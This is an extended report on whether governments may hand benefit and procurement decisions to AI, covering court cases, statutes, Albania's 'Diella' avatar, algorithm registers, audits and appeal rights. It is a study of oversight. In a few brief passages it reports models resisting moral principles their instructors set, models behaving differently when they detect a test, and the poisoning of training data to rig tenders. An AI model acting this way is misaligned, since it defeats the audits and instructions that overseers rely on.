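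In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official had entered some details into a computer, which produced a letter that seemed to let a taxpayer settle his debt, including interest, with a lump sum. The tax office later said it had not agreed to this. Two of the three judges sided with the tax office, holding that there had been no decision because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision had to adapt to automation. The majority's view might allow a government to disown a letter because a machine wrote it, which is a good reason for parliaments to legislate.

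### The German line of authority

Under German constitutional law, a public decision should trace back to the people in two ways, according to *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026). It is not enough that a minister will answer for the result. First, the content of the decision should trace back to the legislature that voters elect, and any interference with freedom or property needs an explicit basis in a statute. Second, the authority of the person who decides should trace back to Parliament, which chooses the government, which in turn consents to the appointment of officials. Normally, only officials appointed this way may exercise public power. Private bodies sometimes may, but this needs an explicit justification, such as their superior expertise.

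German statutes allow tax offices to issue income tax bills entirely by machine unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. The line of content holds, since statutes also set the tax. The line of persons is weaker because nobody decided the individual taxpayer's bill, but properly appointed officials approved the program and can change it. If the program only applies the rates that parliament enacted, little seems to be missing. Engel points out that traffic lights replaced policemen long ago, and few people worry about their democratic legitimacy.

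The model used on Denise's claim would do worse on the same test. A statute makes a partner's income count against her claim, but the rule that a brother's post is evidence of a partner has no basis in statute, and no official chose it. The model learned it from past cases, and the supplier's engineers, who might have noticed, hold no public office. The supplier could perhaps claim the exception for expertise, but a ministry that thinks it has bought a tool is unlikely to have justified handing over a public power.

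There is also some evidence that a model may not follow the moral principles that those in authority give it. Engel reports an experiment in which researchers gave four large language models three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. In two of them, Claude was very hesitant to sacrifice anyone, while the other three models were quite willing. The researchers then told the models which moral principles to follow. Gemini adapted readily and Mistral somewhat, but Llama hardly changed, and Claude was hard to move towards a utilitarian answer. These are artificial puzzles, and newer versions may behave differently. Still, a legislature that permits the use of "a language model" without specifying which one leaves open what moral leanings the model will have.

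In Engel's view, whether AI makes government illegitimate depends on how governments use the technology and contain its risks. Many rules fail because the state can't enforce them, or enforces them only against some groups, so software that applies a rule evenly could make government more legitimate.

### How parliaments have given permission

Finland authorises automated decisions through a general statute. Section 53e of its Administrative Procedure Act lets any authority automate a decision if nothing in the case needs individual judgement, or if an official has already dealt with the part that does. The authority has to write the rules for processing cases in advance, which seems to leave little room for a model that learns its own rules. Finland's tax administration had been automating decisions for years when, in 2019, a deputy parliamentary ombudsman found that the practice lacked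 a proper legal basis. The new provisions did not take effect until 2023.

Germany gives permission sector by sector. Under section 35a of its federal Administrative Procedure Act, a machine may issue a decision without human involvement only if another legal provision allows it and the law leaves no discretion or room for judgement. Tax and social security have separate procedural codes, each with its own permission. This is closer to specific consent than the Finnish approach, but the "legal provision" can be a regulation made by a ministry, so a German automated decision may rest on a permission that parliament never voted on.

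In Australia, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make any decision that the department head could make under social security law. It solves the *Pintarich* problem by treating the program's decision as the department head's own. This protects claimants in one way, since the department can't say that no decision exists. But the section has no exception for decisions that call for judgement, and it attributes decisions to the department head that he or she never considered.

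Britain's Social Security Act 1998 is similarly broad. Where a contractor may make a decision, section 2 also lets a computer make it, with the contractor rather than an official responsible for the computer. In either case, the contractor or official is responsible for running the computer, which is not the same as being responsible for each result.

A government can also buy a system without a law that specifically authorises it, and this is probably easier than it should be. The Finnish and German provisions apply only to software that decides alone, so a model that only recommends decisions may need little more than a budget, a contract and compliance with general rules such as those on data protection. Denise's score would fall into this category. So parliaments have taken most care over programs that apply fixed rules, which are fairly easy to check, and much less over learned models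 that recommend decisions to officials.

### What Australia began in July 2026

Australia has broad permissions like section 6A but no common rules for using them. On 20 July 2026 its government published a list of AI safety priorities, as the law firm Baker McKenzie reported in *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). Under the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, the Attorney-General is to develop a framework "to better regulate the use of automated decision-making within federal ...", with the aim of making decisions fair, accurate and transparent.

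The government announced the start of a policy, not a law. The announcement describes the framework in one sentence and does not list any systems, set a date or mention contractors. Industry Minister Tim Ayres spoke of transparency and a clear code of practice for the whole public service, according to The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*. Researchers at the ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decisions, noted that the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated debt scheme, had recommended such regulation in July 2023, three years before the government promised it.

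Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. A machine-written summary on a parliamentary tracking site, OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), describes risk assessments, explanations for the people affected and a general bar, with exceptions, on automating discretionary judgements. The bill would regulate automation that other laws authorise but would not authorise any itself, so agencies would still need a provision like section 6A to automate decisions. OPAX listed the bill as before parliament, with no votes recorded.

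### Diella, the minister who was not in the cabinet

Albania's government, by contrast, announced the AI before it had explained the law. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI avatar, as a minister who would make public tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) describes public procurement as one of the country's most scandal-prone sectors, and the European Commission has repeatedly named corruption there as an obstacle to Albania joining the EU.

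Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's online portal. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). By September 2025, the Albanian Government had counted 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents bearing Diella's digital seal. Diella therefore had a record as a help desk, but none in evaluating tenders.

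The legal basis for Diella was Article 2 of the decree with which President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama on 12 September. It made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence 'Diella'", according to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. The decree that named the 16 ministers did not include Diella. Some other outlets translate the phrase in Article 2 as "virtual minister" rather than "ministry", which matters because a ministry is an office that a person runs. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Article 100 of the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. Rama's government gave an answer of sorts in a video message to parliament that September, in which the avatar said the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of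 flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*).

Formally, then, Rama was clearly responsible. This looks a little like Carltona, in that a head of government answers for work he doesn't do himself. But Carltona lets someone else exercise a power the minister already has, whereas the decree, as reported, makes Rama responsible for a system without giving him or the system authority to award a contract. Parliament could have granted that authority. Rama's party could pass most legislation alone, though not amend the constitution, according to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that Albania's existing laws did not define how AI could operate or who was legally accountable for what it did.

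In practice, Diella seems to have decided no tenders. Rama had said that the power to choose winners would move from ministries to AI "step-by-step" (Brussels Signal, 2025). In October 2025, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role. In February 2026, the IT expert Besmir Semanaj said there was still no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker (Shehu, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, 2026). In August, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026) described the work on tenders as a future plan whose details were not yet fully set out.

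In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court had already ordered measures including house arrest against senior officials at AKSHI, the agency behind Diella. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, and courts have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. As of August 2026, IntelliNews reported, the director and deputy director had been charged but not indicted, and the contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders. On 26 August police arrested Ergys Agasi, a businessman whom prosecutors call a central figure in the scheme, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026).

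None of this proves that anybody tampered with Diella, but it supports a warning Kayser-Bril gave in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, written in the first weeks after the launch. He argued that rigging a tender is risky for the people involved, and that a system nobody can audit would remove much of that risk, because someone could alter its code or poison its training data to favour a bidder without leaving a trace. AKSHI, which runs Diella, is an office under the Prime Minister's authority, as Tirana Times notes. Since the Prime Minister is also responsible for Diella, an outside check would have to come from elsewhere, such as the prosecutors.

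In the government's defence, a program does not take bribes, and officials have said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, which would meet much of Kayser-Bril's objection if it happened. Rama said of the investigation that "we have to wait and see", according to Koha's *Shqipëria krijoi Diellën për ta luftuar korrupsionin*. A scholar quoted in Alfapress' *New York Times*, a summary of that newspaper's reporting, pointed out that the government had not interfered with the prosecutors. On 25 September 2026 Rama was still promoting the project, telling the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported. In the autumn of 2026 Diella still had a title and the Prime Minister's backing, but no tender decisions had been publicly attributed to it.

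The actor Anila Bisha has sued over the use of her face for the avatar. She says she signed a contract in December 2024 for her image and voice to be used in the e-Albania chatbot for one year, and that nobody told her they would be used for a minister. The government says her claim has no basis. Her complaint is that permission for one purpose was stretched to cover a much bigger one. A voter might object in a similar way if a government relied on an old benefits act that mentions computers to authorise decisions by AI.

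### Is winning an election enough?

One view is that winning an election authorises a government to hand decisions to AI. Voters choose a government to run the state for some years, and they have never approved its methods, such as the telephone or the tax office's database, one by one. If they dislike what a minister does with AI, they can vote for someone else. Asking parliament to approve each system would also be unworkable, because suppliers update models often and members would soon be approving long lists they had not read.

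Engel describes an experiment that gives this view some support. Participants earned money through a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They could pay a little extra for a say in which ones received it. The more influence a scheme offered, the more they would pay to be in it, and the more honestly they paid the tax. But most of them correctly expected others to pick recipients they found acceptable. Engel and colleagues concluded that participants wanted influence mainly to get the results they liked. If voters think about AI in the same way, they may care more about whether housing claims are decided correctly than about who approved the software.

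That reading depends on people expecting the majority to choose something they can live with. Someone like Denise can't count on this, because most voters will never claim a housing allowance and many might accept a few wrongful refusals in exchange for lower spending. The participants also had little to lose, since they were mostly students choosing between good causes.

The opposite view is that some decisions are too important for a general mandate. German law adopts a version of this idea by requiring parliament to settle essential matters itself. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court applied this rule to a new kind of nuclear reactor at Kalkar. The court held that parliament had to decide whether to use nuclear power at all, but that it had already done so in a 1959 act broad enough to cover the new reactor. Lawmakers might have to reconsider if later developments undermined their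 original choice.

The Kalkar judgment suggests a reasonable way to treat old laws that permit the use of computers. A British benefits office that used a program to add up incomes in 1999 was doing roughly what Parliament had in mind. A model that infers from somebody's post that they are hiding a partner goes beyond that, even if it fits the words of the Act, and it seems fair to expect Parliament to look again before a ministry relies on it.

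The case for a general mandate rests on voters being able to remove a government and its policies at the next election. Dependency on the AI system weakens that case if it leaves the new government unable to take the task back. A new government can reverse a tax rise within months, but a delegation of this kind may last well beyond the government that made it. Albania's voters also had no say in advance on Diella, because Rama announced it four months after the election.

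Parliament could give specific consent by voting on kinds of decision, without voting on every system. For instance, it could settle whether a computer-generated score may count towards refusing a housing allowance, and leave the choice of product to the ministry. Requiring such a vote would make sense where a mistake could make someone lose their home or liberty, or where the ministry would struggle to take the work back. A system that sorts the post could go ahead under a general power. The boundary would be hard to draw, and ministries would have a motive to describe their systems as merely advisory, so the rule would have to cover recommendations as well as automated decisions.

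Parliament could also set an expiry date on its permission, so that ministers would have to return and defend the system with figures on its errors. But by then the ministry might have no other way to pay the allowance, leaving members little choice but to renew the permission. An expiry date is therefore of limited use unless the same act requires the ministry to keep enough trained staff to pay the allowance without the system.

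## What disclosure would let the public judge delegated decisions?

Members of parliament need figures on the scoring system's errors before they vote on whether a ministry may keep scoring housing claims, and voters need the same figures to judge those members later. Denise's letter does not mention a score. The ministry may owe her a fuller explanation, but her case could not show how well the system treats other claimants.

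Six mechanisms can inform the public as a whole. The best known is the algorithm register, a public list of the automated systems a government uses, with each system's purpose, owner and safeguards.

| Mechanism | What comes out, from whom and when | Who can verify it | Change it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm register | The agency describes each system, usually at pilot or launch | Outsiders who happen to know of a missing system | Stopping a system; changing the mandate |
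| Impact assessment | The agency sets out likely harms and precautions before use | A regulator or reviewer with access to the test results | The system's rules, while changing them is still cheap |
| Error statistics | The agency reports wrong refusals and wrong payments at fixed intervals | An auditor who rechecks a random sample | The rules; stopping the system |
| Independent audit | An audit office or outside firm reports on data, code and results | Other experts, if the method is public | The rules; stopping the system |
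| Freedom of information | The agency releases code, contracts or internal tests on request | The requester, and anyone who sees the documents | Any level, though often too late for one appeal |
| Failure report | The agency or supplier describes an error after it happens | The people affected and their advisers | Single decisions; the rules |

Most of these disclosures are hard to verify. An agency writes its own register entry and usually its own impact assessment, and readers can't easily tell a careful assessment from a copied one by the published text alone. Failure reports are probably the most useful to someone in Denise's position. If she had read that the model mistakes a relative's post for a partner's, she would have known to ask her brother for a statement.

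### Registers and assessments in four countries

Britain uses the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template whose completed records are published on a public website. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central departments, and agencies that deal with the public, to publish a record for any tool that interacts directly with people or significantly influences a decision about them. Scoring counts as influence, so the duty applies even if an official accepts the tool's output before it takes effect. The duty begins at the pilot stage. When a tool goes out of use, the team should mark its record "Retired".

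Under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), each record has a short part for general readers and a longer one for journalists, campaigners and other specialists. The longer part lists the senior official responsible and the role of any supplier. The standard estimates that most teams can write a record in three to five hours once they have the information.

Departments were nevertheless slow to start publishing records. In March 2024, Public Law Project's *ATRS joint letter* (2024) complained that only seven had appeared, none from the Home Office or DWP. The Data in government blog's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 in May 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, counted 125 in April 2026. A separate compilation, Tesseract's *The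 closest thing to a public register of government AI*, contains 136 records from 73 public bodies, an average of fewer than two each.

It is hard to say whether 136 is a lot, because nobody knows how many tools there are. According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, by the end of 2025 departments, excluding their arm's-length bodies, had published records for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025. But the departments identified those tools themselves. Ian Murray, a minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that no single mechanism counts every AI tool in operation (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

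Murray also explained that the standard is government policy rather than law. The government enforces it through spending controls, which require a team that wants money for a tool to commit first to publishing a record. Committing is easier than publishing, and a team that needs no new money presumably never faces the check. In *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, the UK government asks departments to publish a record or show how they plan to. Public Law Project, a legal charity, compared the rules in Canada, the United States, France, Japan and the EU and recommended a statutory duty instead (*Around the world in AI regulation*).

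The UK government's *Algorithmic transparency records* website lists a mortgage repayment calculator in the same format as tools that assess the risk of reoffending. Visitors can filter the records by organisation, function, region or phase, but not by errors or complaints. Someone worried about wrongful refusals would have to open the records one at a time, and might still find no figures on them.

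The Netherlands opened its national algorithm register in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The Netherlands Court of Audit then made an independent count of government AI systems, which Britain has not done. In *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), it said that 70 organisations had reported 433 AI systems to its auditors, only 5% of which were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. Some of the systems were experiments, and the register has grown since, but the audit shows that the number of entries in a register is little guide to how many systems are missing from it.

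Canada puts more weight on assessment before use. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a federal department to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the result before a system goes live. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels. A score of up to 25% of the maximum is level I, up to 50% is level II, up to 75% is level III, and anything higher is level IV. The software may decide without an official's direct involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where the department also faces stricter rules on review and approval.

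If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk, the questionnaire takes 15% off the impact score. A system that scored 58% would drop from level III to level II, and a human would no longer have to make the final decision. The deduction rewards precautions, but departments fill in the questionnaire themselves and benefit from a lower level. Publishing the answers is the main protection against departments scoring themselves generously, provided that people outside the department read them.

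Disclosure is also incomplete in Canada. In 2024, Joanna Redden's research team at Western University published a register of about 300 automated tools in Canadian government, when the federal government had published fewer than 20 assessments. Many of the 300 fell outside the directive, which covers only administrative decisions and does not apply to systems from before 2020. In November 2025, the government published its own register of about 400 systems.

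American federal agencies report far more. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites an inventory of 3,611 uses of AI, updated in April 2026, of which agencies classed 445 as high-impact. The inventory includes internal uses that Britain would leave out, so the totals don't show which government is more open. Under a 2025 White House memorandum, high-impact uses need testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and a route of appeal. Agencies decide which of their own uses are high-impact, and their classifications exempt about seven in eight from these rules. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate entries in the inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that had filed one.

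### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act will make some of these practices legal duties. Under the Act, systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits are high-risk, a description that fits Denise's ministry well. Before using such a system, a public body must register the use in an EU database and assess the effects on fundamental rights, including who may be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. It must send the full assessment to a supervisory authority and put a summary in the database. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a part of the database that the public cannot see.

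These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this kind of high-risk system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. For older systems in public use, the Act as adopted in 2024 set a deadline of August 2030. A benefits office in the EU could therefore run a model like Denise's for several more years before this part of the Act required it to publish anything.

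The Act's labelling rules, which took effect in August 2026, help people know when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at artificial content. Tsipursky (2026), in *Central Europe's AI Rollout Needs a Public Error Register*, accepts this as a baseline but points out that a citizen cannot learn from a label whether the system misunderstood a request, used stale information or passed an error on to another agency. A label would help Denise even less, because she never dealt with the system herself.

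### Inspection, complaint and who reads the register

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that the US Congress did oversee federal agencies, although it seemed to neglect this duty. They distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, the legislature examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups spot violations and report them. They argued that Congress preferred fire alarms, which took less of legislators' time and directed their attention to problems that somebody cared about.

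Audits and regular error statistics check for problems routinely, while registers and freedom-of-information laws depend mainly on somebody noticing a problem first. Denise doesn't know that a model scored her, so she is unlikely to look it up in a register. A welfare adviser who had seen a dozen odd refusals in a month might search the register, find the model and work out what the claims had in common. Even a complete register won't help expose problems unless somebody like that adviser reads it.

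British research points to the same division of labour. Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* reports that members of the public may not seek out information about algorithms, but liked having it available and wanted specialists to be able to scrutinise it on their behalf. There is much less evidence that specialists actually scrutinise it. The Government Digital Service says that in March 2026 it analysed the published records to evaluate how well they increase public understanding and trust. It gives no result on that page, and the records alone would reveal little about who had read them or what those readers did next.

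Required disclosures can also be hard to find or uninformative. Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, but a year later many of these were not easily accessible or not meaningful, according to ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). Scotland's AI register at least allows public feedback, according to the Scottish Government's *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*.

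The problems that have come to light have mostly needed a determined organisation with time to investigate. Public Law Project, which keeps an independent register of government tools (Public Law Project's *What we do*), used a freedom-of-information request to obtain DWP's internal fairness analysis of its model for Universal Credit advances. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that the analysis had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model picked out. DWP replied that a person always makes the final decision. In the Netherlands, Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, with its code and 315 inputs, and ran it on invented people to see what raised a score (*Inside the Suspicion Machine*, 2023). Rotterdam had stopped using the model in 2021, so the finding came too late to change it.

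In *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) objects to relying on individuals at all to find and report problems. People harmed by a system often can't recognise the problem, and those who do must spend time and money persuading an official to act. Telling them that AI was involved, and where to read more, does little to reduce that burden. He therefore wants the state to look for problems through public assessments before use, periodic audits against standards that include legality, and compulsory incident reports, which could go into a new public register or the ATRS. An independent authority, accountable to Parliament, could enforce audits and prevent a system from being used.

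The proposal would in effect add many more patrols. This would address a real weakness of fire alarms, which place the burden on the people least able to bear it. But an auditor works from a list of things to check, and "post for a claimant's brother" would probably not have been on it. The first sign of that fault would come from claimants or their advisers. Auditors would find more if they read the appeals and complaints before deciding which cases to sample.

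It also matters whom an auditor works for. A firm that the supplier pays, and that sees only the documents the supplier selects, is unlikely to find many problems. In a 2021 conference poster, Loi and Spielkamp distinguish accountability directly to the public from accountability through auditors who can see what the public can't. They reviewed 16 guidelines for AI in the public sector and concluded that the debate needed more clarity about what auditors are entitled to and what their audits are for.

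A public audit office with full access can embarrass a government far more. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that only three met all its basic requirements. Some AI models behave differently when they detect a test, so an audit needs to cover real decisions as well as trial cases.

### Which errors to count

Agencies often have appeal figures available, but these can make a system look more or less accurate than it is. Suppose a ministry refuses 1,000 claims on a model's recommendation, 60 people appeal, and 30 win. The ministry can truthfully announce that 97% of refusals stand, while a campaigner can point out that half of all appeals succeed. Neither figure shows how many of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, because 940 people never appealed.

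To find out, the ministry could pick 200 refusals at random and have experienced staff decide them again without seeing the score. If 24 turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 12%, or about 120 people. Appeals have helped 30 of them. Because the sample is small, the true number could reasonably be between about 75 and 165 (a 95% confidence interval). Even 75 is more than double the number who won their appeals.

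The ministry also needs to check a sample of the claims it paid. If staff recheck 500 of the 19,000 paid claims and find ten mistakes, the estimated error rate is 2%. The public can then compare the model's errors with those of the old system. If 8% of refusals and 3% of payments were wrong when officials worked alone, then for the same number of claims the model has led to about 190 fewer wrong payments and 40 more wrong refusals. Voters can debate whether a wrong refusal is more than 4.75 times as bad as a wrong payment (190 ÷ 40) without knowing any computer science. Those who think it is should want the old arrangement back, or a higher threshold.

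An overall rate can still hide a group that fares much worse. If only 50 of the 1,000 refusals concern people who share a home with relatives, a random sample of 200 will include about ten of them, too few to judge how that group is treated. The ministry would have to sample more heavily wherever complaints suggest a problem.

### Do people judge better when they see more?

Experiments give only limited support to the intuitive idea that people who can see how a model works are better at telling when it is wrong.

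*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Some participants saw which features the model used and how much each one counted, while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw these details for a simple model were better at guessing what it would predict. But they were no better at following it when that would have helped, and they were worse at correcting its large mistakes, such as an inflated price for a one-bedroom, three-bathroom flat. The researchers suspected information overload, and the disadvantage disappeared when they pointed out the unusual combination of rooms to participants.

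Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Even an explanation with no content may win trust. Eiband and colleagues (2019) gave users of a nutrition app either real explanations or empty ones that sounded like reasons, and both produced similar levels of trust. The study had only 30 participants, so the evidence is weak.

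None of these experiments involved a register or a benefits office, and a journalist with a month to study a record may do much better than a paid volunteer with a few minutes. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that adding technical detail to a record will by itself help people notice mistakes. A line such as "this model often misreads shared addresses" seems more likely to help, since it tells readers where the model goes wrong. The experiments also suggest that trust is a poor measure of a register's success, because a register does harm if it leads people to trust a bad system more.

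### Secrecy, gaming, overload and power

Suppliers often resist disclosure because it would reveal trade secrets, they say. The British policy on scope and exemptions says that companies that want to sell algorithms for use on the public should be comfortable with this level of openness, and that public bodies should make the expectation clear when they invite bids. Agencies may withhold whatever they could withhold under freedom-of-information law, but the policy warns that reading the commercial exemption broadly would defeat the policy's purpose. Much of what voters need to know is not a trade secret. The threshold of 70 and the share of wrong refusals describe how the ministry treats claimants, and publishing them would not let a competitor copy the model.

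The risk of gaming is more serious in fraud detection. If the ministry reveals that it looks for a second name at an address, a claimant with an undeclared partner can have the partner's post sent elsewhere. British guidance reasonably suggests describing the data in general terms in such cases. Error rates can stay public, because a cheat learns nothing useful from them. An auditor can examine the sensitive inputs in private, and Mackenzie-Gray Scott accepts closed proceedings where confidentiality requires them. But keeping the inputs secret also means that honest people like Denise's brother don't know to redirect their post.

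The ATRS's division into a short part and a long part is a sensible start on reducing information overload. But somebody still has to look at the records together. Tesseract observes that when records are published one at a time, readers can see each disclosure but not the overall pattern.

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), the media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford describe ten limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. For example, disclosure can bury important facts in a mass of material, and people can see inside a system without understanding how it behaves among people and institutions. They also warn that transparency can come without the power to force change. If a government reveals a failing and nobody can make it act, people may become more cynical.

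This is a strong argument that publication isn't enough, but a weaker one against publishing at all, since a court or a parliament can hardly correct a fault it doesn't know about. A government could link publication to correction by attaching a duty to each important figure. For instance, the law could require the ministry to suspend the model, or explain itself to a parliamentary committee, once wrong refusals pass 10%. The ministry would then have a motive to measure them badly, which is a good reason to let the audit office choose the sample.

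### Could AI make government easier to scrutinise?

Caputo argues that AI, besides needing explanation itself, could help explain government, much of which is very hard to follow even without AI. His history of American administrative law starts in 1887, when Congress set up an expert commission to regulate the railways. Experts made government more capable, but courts, legislators and voters found their decisions difficult to understand. In response, the law came to require records, reasons and procedures, which piled up until they too became an obstacle to understanding. A recent revision of one number, the US limit on fine particles in the air, took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and came with a 200-page official explanation.

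In the past, somebody had to read all of this. Caputo argues that AI can translate technical material, identify the assumptions a conclusion depends on, and let outsiders question a huge record with little effort. Overseers could then examine the substance of a decision, whereas now they often check only that the paperwork exists.

He also proposes three legal changes. A "Model and System Dossier" would record each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A rule on material changes would specify when an update is large enough to require a new public procedure, which would address the problem of a supplier retraining Denise's model over a weekend. Finally, courts would give weight to an agency's use of AI if the agency had audited the system against set standards, a principle he calls "deference to audit". One audit could then support thousands of decisions. But if courts are more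 lenient with agencies that pass an audit, agencies will want audits they are sure to pass, so it would matter a great deal who writes the standards.

A modest version of AI-assisted scrutiny already exists in Australia. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* page uses an AI model to compare successive versions of the department's published statement on AI and list what has changed. In February 2026 it recorded a new promise that a human would check all AI outputs before use, and the removal of a promise to make efforts to protect the public from negative impacts. Few people would have compared the two versions by hand. A journalist or a senator can now ask the department about the removal, though it doesn't prove that the department treats anyone worse.

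Such tools depend on what agencies write down. If Denise's ministry never rechecks its refusals, the tools cannot work out its error rate. A model that summarises the evidence may also share blind spots with the model it examines, a problem Kolt warned about when one AI system is used to watch another. Caputo thinks the basic version could work with existing systems, but only after testing in each field. Where records are well kept, the case that AI will reduce the work of scrutiny seems fairly strong.

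### A specimen entry

Denise's ministry might publish the entry below if its register were meant to support correction. Like a British record, the entry starts with the purpose and the responsible official. It then adds results, known faults and what happens next. The names and figures are invented, and the figures match the earlier example.

| Field | Entry | Level of change it supports |
|---|---|---|
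| Purpose | Housing Claims Check estimates, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that a claimant has a partner with undeclared income. | All |
| Part in the decision | Above 70, it recommends refusal. Officials accepted 97% of recommendations last quarter. | The mandate: is this really advice? |
| Responsible | The Director of Housing Payments, who set the threshold at 70 on 3 March. The supplier did not choose it. | The rules |
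| Data | Bank records and address records. The audit office has inspected the full list of inputs. | One decision; the rules |
| Wrong refusals | 24 of 200 in a random recheck (12%; likely range 7.5% to 16.5%). Before the system: 8%. | The rules; the system |
| Wrong payments | 10 of 500 in a random recheck (2%). Before the system: 3%. | The rules; the system |
| Appeals | 60 from 1,000 refusals; 30 succeeded. | One decision |
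| Known fault | A relative's post at the claimant's address can raise the score. Affected claimants can send a statement from the relative. The ministry will recheck earlier refusals of this kind by 30 June and write to everyone concerned. | One decision; the rules |
| Last change | The supplier retrained the model on 12 January. The figures above are from after that date. | The rules |
| Limit | If wrong refusals exceed 10%, the ministry must correct the fault or suspend the system within 60 days. **Limit exceeded on 2 April.** | The system |
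| Without the system | Staff can decide claims by hand. Last full trial: one week in February, with an average delay of nine days. | The system |
| Authority | The act that allows computers a part in benefit decisions. Parliament has not voted on the use of scores. | The mandate |
| Checked by | The national audit office chose both samples. Checkers did not see the scores. | All |

Most of this would take no longer to write than a British record. The rechecks are the main expense, since 700 files at two hours each take 1,400 hours, or the work of about three full-time staff for the quarter. That expense has to be weighed against the harm to some 90 people whom the ministry wrongly refused and who never won an appeal. Together they go without £34,200 a month. The rechecks would also keep the three staff in practice at deciding claims without a score.

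## Can a person challenge a decision made by AI?

A published error rate of 12% helps voters judge the ministry, but it doesn't get Denise her £380. To get the money, she has to find out that a score counted against her, get reasons, reach someone who can reconsider her claim, and persuade that person or a tribunal. Then the ministry has to pay her. Other claimants with the same problem benefit only if the ministry also looks for them.

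Some wrongly refused claimants drop out at each step of a challenge. If seven in ten get past each of the first four steps, only 24% (0.7⁴) reach the end, which is close to the 30 out of 120 who won in the earlier example. Even if everyone got past one of these steps, the share would rise to just 34%. So a ministry that only adds a paragraph about AI to its letters shouldn't expect many more corrections.

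### Which rights apply

Claimants in the EU can rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but rewrote the part on automated decisions in 2025.

| Rule | When it applies | What the person gets | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | No such decision unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents | 2018 |
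| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The same kind of decision | On request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" | 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | A high-risk system makes a decision about a person or helps to make it | Notice that the system is in use | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a high-risk system's output has such effects, and the person thinks it harms their health, safety or rights | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, with a complication |
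| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Notice, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision | February 2026 |

Article 22 of the GDPR lets people demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest an automated decision when its legal basis is a contract or their consent. A benefits office normally relies on a law instead, and that law must contain its own "suitable measures" to protect people. A claimant therefore needs to know the national statute as well as the GDPR.

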